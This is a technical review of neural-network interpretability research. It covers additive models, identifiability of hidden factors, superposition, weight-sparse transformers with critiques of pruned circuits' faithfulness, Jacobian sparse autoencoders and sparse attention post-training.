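Statisticians often accept the additive limit on purpose. A generalised additive model predicts the outcome, or a transformation of it such as its logarithm, with a sum of one-feature functions, so a reader can plot each function and see its feature's whole contribution. Di Cecco retells a well-known case in which patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk in an additive model of pneumonia deaths. The pattern came from how hospitals triaged them, and an ordinary network would have used it without anyone noticing.

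The usual compromise is to add functions of two features, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. Marcinkevičs and Vogt report that on the pneumonia data, such a model matched uninterpretable methods. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) points out that the number of possible pairs grows quickly. D features form D(D − 1)/2 pairs, so 45 features form 990.

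*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) allows interactions among more than two features. Three features can interact only if every two of them do, so the method can build larger groups from smaller ones instead of testing every combination. Depending on its settings, the resulting model can range from purely additive to a full network. Leaving out most interactions also makes some explanations easier to compute. Finding a provably minimal set of features that is sufficient for a prediction is computationally intractable for neural networks in general, but Refaeli and Elboher (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give efficient algorithms for networks whose interactions are sparse enough.

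Most of the interactions that a network learns may be unnecessary for accuracy, though a few matter. Di Cecco trained a network to predict house prices in California from eight features and added the average square of Q to the loss. A strong penalty reduced this average from 0.86 to about 0.0001 and raised the squared error on test data from 0.370 to 0.470. The prices had a variance of 1.31, so the share of variance explained fell from 72% to 64%. A weaker penalty removed 91% of the interactions and raised the error by only 0.008. On three clinical datasets, every additive method predicted better than the ordinary network. The size of an interaction is a poor guide to whether it matters, since across four datasets its size before the penalty barely predicted whether the penalised network kept it.

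Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, combined the additive form with both sparsity and orthogonality. Their network computes

f(x) = μ + β₁h₁(w₁ · x) + … + β_k h_k(w_k · x)

where each hⱼ is a small network with a single input, namely a weighted sum of the features. The weight vectors have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal to one another, an L1 penalty favours weight vectors with few features, and another penalty keeps each hⱼ smooth. At the strictest sparsity setting each vector contains only one feature, and the network becomes an ordinary additive model.

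At looser settings the network can represent interactions, because orthogonal vectors may share features. The product, for example, is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The weight vectors here point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so they are orthogonal. When Yang and colleagues simulated data from a function containing x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, their network learned approximately these squares of sums and differences. Orthogonality therefore allows interactions that strictly disjoint inputs would exclude, but a reader has to recognise that two curves together represent a product.

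They compared the network with a less constrained version in six simulations with ten features and 10,000 examples. In four of them, the squared errors of the two versions differed by at most 0.006, and the constrained version did better in three of the four. It did worse in the other two, with errors of 1.010 against 1.001 and 1.027 against 1.003. Random noise accounts for an error of about 1, so most of the avoidable error in the last case came from the constraints. The true function in that case was a sine multiplied by an exponential, and the two factors had overlapping inputs. The constrained network was easier to interpret, however. In the simulation that matched its assumptions, it recovered all four components, while the less constrained version split one sine curve into two similar ones.

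Orthogonality does not always lead to a unique answer. Yang and colleagues prove that their components are unique if at most one hⱼ is linear and any quadratic ones have different coefficients. When two coefficients are equal, as in

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

both sides use orthogonal vectors and describe the same function. A sparsity penalty picks the left side. That is the right choice only if x₁ and x₂ really act separately, and the function itself cannot settle this.

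### When sparse influences identify the hidden factors

The same ambiguity arises when hidden factors, such as the position of a lamp in a photograph, produce the data. The factors s₁, …, s_n produce the observed features x through an unknown function, x = f(s). This function is the decoder, and its inverse, from data to factors, is the encoder. A model is identifiable if enough data determine the factors, apart from their order and the scale on which each is measured.

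Independence alone does not identify the true factors. If s₁ and s₂ are independent standard normal variables, then so are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, and the data cannot show which pair is the true one. Another construction gives independent outputs for almost any data. The first output is the rank of x₁ among all examples, and the second is the rank of x₂ among examples with the same x₁. These outputs usually mix the true factors. Researchers therefore add assumptions about the decoder.

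Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume what they call structural sparsity: for every factor, there is a set of observed features that have only that factor in common. Consider a chain of ten factors and ten features in which

x₁ = s₁, x₂ = s₁ + s₂, x₃ = s₂ + s₃, …, x₁₀ = s₉ + s₁₀

Only s₄ influences both x₄ and x₅, so s₄ meets the condition. All the other factors meet it too, except s₁₀, which influences only x₁₀, a feature that s₉ also influences. If s₁₀ also influences x₁, the chain becomes a ring and all ten factors meet the condition.

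The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent, that there are as many features as factors, and that the decoder is smooth with a smooth inverse. The decoder's derivatives must vary enough between examples, so the linear chain would need some curvature to qualify. The learned decoder must reproduce the distribution of the data exactly and have no more non-zero derivatives than the true decoder. A derivative counts as non-zero if it is non-zero anywhere, so the theorem concerns global dependence. Under these conditions, each learned factor is an invertible function of exactly one true factor. The idea behind the proof is that mixing the factors would make the decoder denser.

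Zheng and colleagues also describe where the assumption fails. If several microphones stand close together in a safari park, each records almost every animal, and no set of recordings has just one animal in common. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the result to data with more features than factors. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves, under related assumptions, that the pattern of which factors influence which features is identifiable up to relabelling.

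### Orthogonal influences rule out some false answers

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, assume orthogonality instead of sparsity. Their example is a party where microphones record several speakers at once. Each speaker's influence on the recordings is a column of the decoder's Jacobian, and the speakers presumably did not choose their positions to suit one another. In high dimensions, directions chosen independently are usually close to orthogonal, so the method assumes that the columns are exactly orthogonal. It measures violations by

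Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log |det J|

The first part is the logarithm of the volume the columns would span if they were orthogonal, and the second is the logarithm of the volume they actually span. For the first two features of the chain above, the columns are (1, 1) and (0, 1), with lengths √2 and 1 and a determinant of 1. The difference is log √2, or about 0.35, so the chain is sparse without being orthogonal. The reverse is also possible, because a rotation is orthogonal even when it mixes every factor into every feature.

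Gresele and colleagues prove that their assumption excludes the solutions built from ranks if at least two observed features are dependent. For decoders that preserve angles, it also excludes most solutions that rotate normal variables, if the rotation involves a non-normal factor. However, solutions other than the true factors sometimes remain. For example, if the observed features x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, the factors may be the features themselves or their distance r from the origin and their angle θ. Both pairs satisfy every assumption, because r and θ are also independent and their columns are also orthogonal. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes further exceptional cases and proves only a weaker form of identifiability for orthogonal decoders. Orthogonal influences are therefore useful evidence for a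 set of factors, but weaker evidence than structural sparsity where its conditions hold.

### Recovering groups of factors

Some results recover groups of factors rather than single factors, and these don't require independence. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, consider images of several objects, each described by a group of factors such as position, size and colour. They assume that every pixel depends on at most one object, and that no object's pixels can be split into two sets that share no information about its factors, since such an object could count as two. An invertible encoder then gives each true object its own group, provided that it has the right number of factors and that its decoder makes each pixel depend on at most one group. The proof works by counting factors. If one group held everything needed to draw parts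 of two objects, too few factors would remain for the rest of the scene.

To measure violations, Brady and colleagues multiply the sizes of a pixel's gradients with respect to each pair of objects and add up the products. The sum is zero only if no pixel depends on two objects. In experiments on synthetic data, the models that reconstructed the data well and had a low sum also recovered the objects.

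Their definition lets a pixel belong to different objects in different scenes, but the theorem's other assumptions limit this freedom. The theorem also assumes that objects can have any combination of properties. If the decoder's derivatives are continuous, the crossing-lines argument about max(x₁, x₂) then shows that when two objects can each affect a pixel, both affect it at once in some scene, which violates the definition. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that reflections, translucent objects and the edges of objects that hide others violate their assumptions, so the theorem is an idealisation for ordinary photographs.

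In *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) allow influences to overlap. They aim to change the style of a text, such as its tense or sentiment, without changing its content. Both can influence the same word, and style can depend on content. For example, reviewers call food "tasty" but not films. The method assumes that each style factor influences fewer features than each content factor. If the decoder is also invertible and its derivatives vary enough, making the learned style factors' influence as sparse as possible recovers the content factors as a group.

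Recovering the style requires a further assumption that the influences overlap only partially, meaning that in every pair of a content factor and a style factor, each influences some feature that the other does not. The training objective therefore also minimises the number of features that the learned content and style factors share. Yan and colleagues argue that this assumption suits language better than structural sparsity, because a topic affects many words at once. The result is weaker than under structural sparsity, because factors may remain mixed within each group.

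In *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, Nguyen and Fu (2025) assume that the factors affect the features in sufficiently different ways, which includes each factor having a dominant positive effect on some feature and a dominant negative effect on another. They do not need sparsity or orthogonality. Their method maximises the volume spanned by the columns of the decoder's Jacobian while capping the L1 norm of each row. The table shows how well several methods recovered three factors from simulated data, measured by R² averaged over ten trials, where 1 means perfect recovery.

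| Observed features | No penalty | Orthogonality | Sparsity | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The standard deviations are between 0.08 and 0.17, so small differences mean little. Nguyen and Fu designed the data to suit their own method, which did best when there were many features per factor. The sparsity penalty beat no penalty in all four rows, and orthogonality made hardly any difference. But the simulated data also favoured sparsity, because about half of the features depended almost entirely on a single factor.

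### Hidden units run in the opposite direction

All of these theorems concern the decoder, which goes from factors to data. A hidden unit takes the data as its input, so its attributions belong to the encoder. A sparse decoder can have a dense encoder. In the chain of ten factors, the decoder's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and just below it, which makes 19 non-zero entries. Solving for the factors one at a time gives

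s₁ = x₁, s₂ = x₂ − x₁, s₃ = x₃ − x₂ + x₁, …

A unit that computes s₁₀ therefore needs all ten features, and the inverse has 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 non-zero entries. In the ring, if each feature is one factor plus half of its neighbour, the decoder has only 20 non-zero entries, but all 100 entries of the encoder are non-zero.

An attribution penalty would favour the wrong units here. Compare ten units that compute the true factors of the chain with ten units that each copy one feature:

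| | Units that compute the factors | Units that copy the features |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero attributions | 55 | 10 |
| Average L1 norm per unit | 5.5 | 1 |
| Average absolute cosine between units | 0.68 | 0 |
| Factors mixed in each unit | 1 | 2 (1 in the first unit) |

The copies score better on every measure that TANGOS uses, but nine of them mix two factors. The penalty pushes the network away from the true factors, though the prediction loss might still favour them if the outcome depended on them in a complicated way.

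In some cases the two directions agree. If every feature depends on only one factor, each factor can be computed from its own features, and the encoder's units need not share any. Orthogonality is also preserved when there are as many features as factors. A Jacobian with orthogonal columns is a rotation or reflection O multiplied by a diagonal matrix D of column lengths, so its inverse is D⁻¹Oᵀ, whose rows are orthogonal. If the assumption of Gresele and colleagues holds, units that compute the true factors have zero attribution overlap, as the orthogonalization term requires. Zero overlap doesn't guarantee that units compute the true factors, since the copies in the table also have it.

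Zheng and colleagues' theorem requires a sparse decoder, but in their experiments they penalized the L1 norm of the encoder's Jacobian. This worked well on their simulated data, and on drawings of triangles the learned factors corresponded to rotation, width, height and grey level. These results are encouraging for penalties on encoders, but they do not test the theorem's condition, and the chain shows how much a penalty on the encoder can differ from one on the decoder.

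When there are more features than factors, the encoder is not unique. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, both equal a single factor s. Then x₁, x₂, their average and 3x₁ − 2x₂ all equal s on every possible example, but the attributions of these four encoders are (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (3, −2). The attributions partly describe how the unit would respond to impossible inputs, in which the two features differ.

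*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for decoders that add up a separate function for each group of factors, plus limited interactions between the groups. This structure is easy to build into a decoder or to enforce with a penalty on its derivatives. But if the number of features is at least the cube of the number of factors, an encoder for such a decoder can have almost any first derivatives and any second derivatives at a given point. An image with 30,000 pixel values meets this condition for up to 31 factors. The encoder's derivatives keep the structure only along the directions in which real data vary, and those directions are unknown for combinations of factors missing from the training data. Brady and colleagues conclude that explicitly imposing the right structure on an encoder is generally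 infeasible.

A network trained only to predict an outcome has no decoder to penalise. It also may not preserve all the factors, while the theorems require a model that accounts for all the data. Brady and colleagues found that, on synthetic images of unfamiliar combinations of objects and backgrounds, encoders trained from scratch mostly did poorly and needed pretraining on much more data to improve. Models that learned a decoder and then inverted it improved without extra data.

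## Sparse connections and sparse computation in language models

Attribution penalties such as TANGOS suit tables with a few dozen columns. Language models take text as input, which has no columns, and many of their hidden units are dozens of layers away from it. Researchers who want readable units in language models therefore mostly restrict the connections between units. In small models they have traced simple behaviours to about a dozen units, but critics doubt that the full models use those units as shown in the researchers' diagrams.

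### Why input attributions fit text poorly

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. One could take derivatives with respect to these numbers, but a small change to one of them gives a list that belongs to no token, just as no edit to a text makes "cat" slightly more like "dog". A single number in an embedding also has no obvious meaning, unlike age or blood pressure. The role of each position varies between texts too. The seventh token may be a verb in one and a comma in another, so "this unit depends on few features" has no fixed meaning across a dataset.

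Long inputs make the Jacobian very large. A small model that reads 256 tokens, with 2,048 numbers for each token, has 524,288 inputs. For 1,000 hidden units, the Jacobian has about 524 million entries per text, compared with 45,000 for the same number of units on the chemical data that Jeffares and colleagues used. Depth also makes derivatives less reliable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found integrated gradients noisy on deep models.

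Connections between units are easier to work with. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies to the current token. The other layers, called MLPs, contain ordinary hidden units and process each token separately. Each number in the residual stream is called a channel. Each weight connects a unit to one channel, so setting the weight to zero removes that connection.

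### Superposition

Most units in an ordinary language model respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own unit.

Two units can represent three concepts in this way. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a concept, a later layer takes the inner product of the activations with the concept's direction and applies a ReLU.

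| Concepts present | Activations of the two units | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readings are exact when only one concept is present, but wrong when two appear together. If most concepts are rare, two seldom appear together, so the network gains more from representing the extra concept than it loses from these errors. But the first unit now responds to all three concepts, so no simple description fits it.

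In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 units in each MLP layer to be active on any token. These units were fairly easy to describe. When the researchers compressed such a layer into an ordinary dense one, each dense unit mixed about 150 of the original units.

If superposition is the problem, one remedy is to give the network many more units and far fewer connections per unit, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many units.

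### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a small set of units (nodes) and connections (edges) that carries out one behaviour of a network. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it by fixing those activations at a constant. Zero ablation sets them to 0, and mean ablation sets each one to its average over a dataset.

Arora and colleagues define two scores for such a test. Let m measure the behaviour, for example how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form to the wrong one. Then

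faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

Suppose that m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

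The faithfulness score measures whether the circuit alone gives the same result as the full model. This is a weaker test than the ordinary meaning of "faithful", which is that an explanation describes what the network computes, because a circuit can reach the same result through a different computation.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025; later published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning). This is the best-known attempt to train a language model with readable circuits.

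After each ordinary training step, their algorithm keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a step produces the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 and the budget is two non-zero weights, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.6. The next step still updates the zeroed weights, so they can become non-zero again if they grow large enough. Training starts with a dense network and usually lowers the budget steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Activations are also mildly sparse, with a quarter of them non-zero at each node location.

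This method avoids two weaknesses of an L1 penalty. It sets weights to exactly zero, and it doesn't reward shrinking the remaining weights, because the budget limits only how many weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to the count, which gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that each unit ends up with a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in a dense model. As in the three-unit network at the start, few connections do not guarantee sparse input attributions, because an attention head may average over every token in the text.

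The models learned from Python code written by other language models. To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

For each task, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. Their pruning algorithm gives each node a number that switches it on or off, and mean-ablates the nodes that are off. It trains these numbers to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. Since a switch has no useful derivative, the algorithm uses the derivative of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct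 answer.

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the sparse model's circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary, at least under mean ablation.

### A circuit of twelve nodes

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full. The opening quotation mark shares a token with a bracket, either (" or ('.

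1. In the first MLP layer, one unit is positive for both tokens and so detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one, so its sign gives the type.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
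3. A positive value there raises the probability of a closing double mark, and a negative value that of a single one.

The four main components (the two MLP units, the attention key and the attention value) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

Another circuit gives stronger evidence, because it led to predictions about the full model. This circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the full model uses this method, it should fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues found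 that the full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and that the failures tracked the weakening signal. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, which suggests that they use a similar method.

These are favourable cases, since Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks for their apparent simplicity. Each task took about a day of a researcher's time. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They only partly explain the circuit that tracks a variable's type.

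### Width, capability and cost

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because there are more possible places for the non-zero connections and each unit ends up with fewer of them. The trade-off between capability and circuit size therefore becomes less severe as the network grows.

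This improvement has a limit, as Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the largest language models have many thousands of times more. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. This is partly because graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both the size limit and the inefficiency as unsolved.

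A sparse model might instead help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple functions that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's quotation-type channel as if the string had opened with a single quotation mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and both tests used models with only four layers.

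### Evidence that the pruned circuits are unfaithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories, and the main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori gives four reasons to doubt that they show how the full models work.

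**Pruning can find a circuit for a nonsense task.** One ordinary task is to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which are implausible continuations in English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but the full model has no mechanism for the nonsense task, so the circuit can't be revealing one.

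**Pruning removes important attention patterns.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to all tokens. The circuit still works because pruning kept only values that are large on names and tiny elsewhere, so their average over all tokens mostly reflects the name. The circuit therefore omits the step the full model uses to find the name.

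**Pruning can change a node's role.** One node has a positive activation on male names in the full model and a negative activation on female names in the pruned one. Another detects questions after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question. In a third case, a node at the final token depends on the first person's gender only after pruning.

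**Circuits generalise differently from the model.** In this test the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori pruned only on examples in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender examples and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have matched the first person's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both people had the same gender, so they had used the opposite of the second person's gender.

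Pruning can choose which nodes to keep, and this can explain these results. Suppose one node raises the score of "when" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Their effects cancel in the full model, but a circuit that keeps only the first node strongly predicts "when". There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and pruning searches among them for a combination that gives the desired answer.

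Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, offers another shortcut. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so layer normalisation magnifies whatever is left. If 100 nodes each contribute 0.01 to the correct answer, five of them contribute 0.05 in total, and magnifying that by 20 restores the full effect. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Their behaviour on same-gender examples improved in one model and got worse in another, so this shortcut is only part of the problem.

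Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori accepts that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she". One reply published with Drori's post reports that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits, but agrees that the changed roles of nodes are a clear demonstration. Another reply suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to ablate to maximize the loss. A circuit that relies on convenient cancellations would fail this test.

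Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not meet a demanding standard called causal scrubbing. Among other things, it requires that replacing an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes on other text make no difference. They argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make a model look more readable than it is. Drori's results weaken that argument, although nobody has yet shown how often the same failures occur under mean ablation.

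Drori criticizes the pruning method but draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. The bracket circuit is still fairly credible despite this criticism, because it correctly predicted unexpected mistakes by the unpruned model. The sixteen-fold difference in size shows that a search finds smaller working circuits in sparse models, but these may not be the circuits that the models use.

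In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution. They trained a weight-sparse version of GPT-2 Small and looked for circuits for four tasks. On two of the tasks, ablating the circuit hardly lowered the model's performance or even raised it, so the circuit was not necessary. But their model kept about 32% of its weights and had no activation sparsity, and they chose nodes by ranking them instead of training switches, so this is a weak test of models that keep one weight in 1,000.

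Their own method starts from a dense model and approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a new unit with few connections. After some further training, the converted GPT-2 predicted text as well as the weight-sparse model (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45) with the same number of non-zero weights. The conversion needed 21 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for training the weight-sparse model. That figure excludes the original training of GPT-2, but a researcher studying an existing model doesn't have to repeat that training. Ablating the converted model's circuits lowered performance on all four tasks.

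### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to skip pruning and study individual weights in the full model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can capture when a given weight matters.

They set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those places and writes candidate rules as short computer programs, for example "the current token is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, they keep the weight at zero and restore it only where the rule applies. Recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs. They then restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, and call the share repaired the inverse. The score is

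min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.00004, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the increase down only to 0.00038, the inverse is 0.05 and the score is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes rules that score well by covering almost all of the text.

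The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked the rules on text not used to write them. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably across ten separate samples of text.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
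| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter check widens the gap between sparse and dense models because most of the dense models' apparent successes depended on the sample. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract of the same work for the 2026 machine learning conference, gives ranges of 17–35% and 5–9%, which match the more lenient column.

Drori's objection does not apply to this test, because the test removes one weight and leaves the rest of the model intact. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, since they share an architecture and training data. However, removing a single weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which makes any rule hard to confirm. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, so effect size does not explain the whole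 gap between sparse and dense models.

Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strict test. Some may have failed only because the rules were too simple. Most rules look up a single token, and none that the researchers saw could track a state such as being inside an unfinished string. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. In one unit that responds to numbers, for example, different incoming weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

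### A Jacobian penalty between learned features

Another method applies the Jacobian to the features learned by the sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier, instead of to tokens. Only a few features are active on each token, but the connections between a layer's input and output features can still be dense, with each output feature depending on every active input feature.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. Let s be the input features and t the output features, with k of each active at a time. The loss is

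reconstruction errors + (λ / k²) · Σᵢⱼ |∂tᵢ/∂sⱼ|

The second part is an L1 penalty like the specialization term in TANGOS, but applied to an existing model that stays unchanged. With 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, but only the derivatives between active features matter, and with k = 32 there are at most 1,024 of them. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these derivatives with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of autoencoders with the penalty on a small model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary one, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

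Farnik and colleagues tested the method on three language models with between 70 and 410 million weights. With a well-chosen λ, the reconstructions were only slightly worse and far fewer derivatives exceeded fixed thresholds, though that may partly be because the derivatives were smaller, not sparser. They also applied the method to models whose weights they had reset to random values. The Jacobians were much less sparse in these models, which suggests that the sparsity partly reflects structure learned in training.

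Derivatives can mislead about large changes, as they did for max(x₁, x₂), but this was a minor problem here. Farnik and colleagues lowered input features by 1, a large change for features with a median value of 2.5, and in 97.7% of pairs the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted.

In an automated test, the features were about as easy to describe as those of ordinary autoencoders. The penalty therefore simplifies the connections between features without making the features themselves easier to describe. It also covers only one MLP layer at a time and no attention layers.

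### Sparse attention in models of up to 7 billion weights

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) make attention sparse in models that are already trained. They add a gate between every token and each token it can attend to. The gate from token i to token j opens with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where q is the query, k is the key and σ is the sigmoid function. A closed gate blocks all information along that link. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target.

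To enforce this condition, training minimises

expected number of open gates + λ · (prediction loss − target)

and adjusts λ as it goes. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and accuracy counts for more. When the loss is below it, λ falls and training closes more gates. The researchers thus choose how much accuracy to give up, and training finds how much sparsity that buys.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention links kept |
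|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Over 512 tokens, an attention head has 131,328 possible links if each token can attend to itself and all earlier ones. Keeping 0.44% of these leaves about 580, or little more than one per token. The larger model's loss rose by about 0.05, which raises its perplexity by roughly 5%. Its scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

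Circuits also shrank. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, 9 attention heads accounted for 90% of the sparse version's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Draye and colleagues ranked components by their individual effects and kept the top ones, which leaves much less room for cancellations than training switches does. However, they reported whichever of zero and mean ablation gave the smaller circuit.

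This method scales far better than weight-sparse training and loses little accuracy. But it leaves the MLP layers dense, so it simplifies the paths that carry information between tokens but not the units that process it. Draye and colleagues also note that performance may drop more on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

### Ordinary units may be sparse enough

Arora and colleagues challenged the assumption, shared by all of these methods, that the units of an ordinary model are a poor basis for circuits. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with no special training, chooses the right verb form after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". About 200 MLP units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is about as few as with sparse autoencoder features, which take a lot of extra compute to train.

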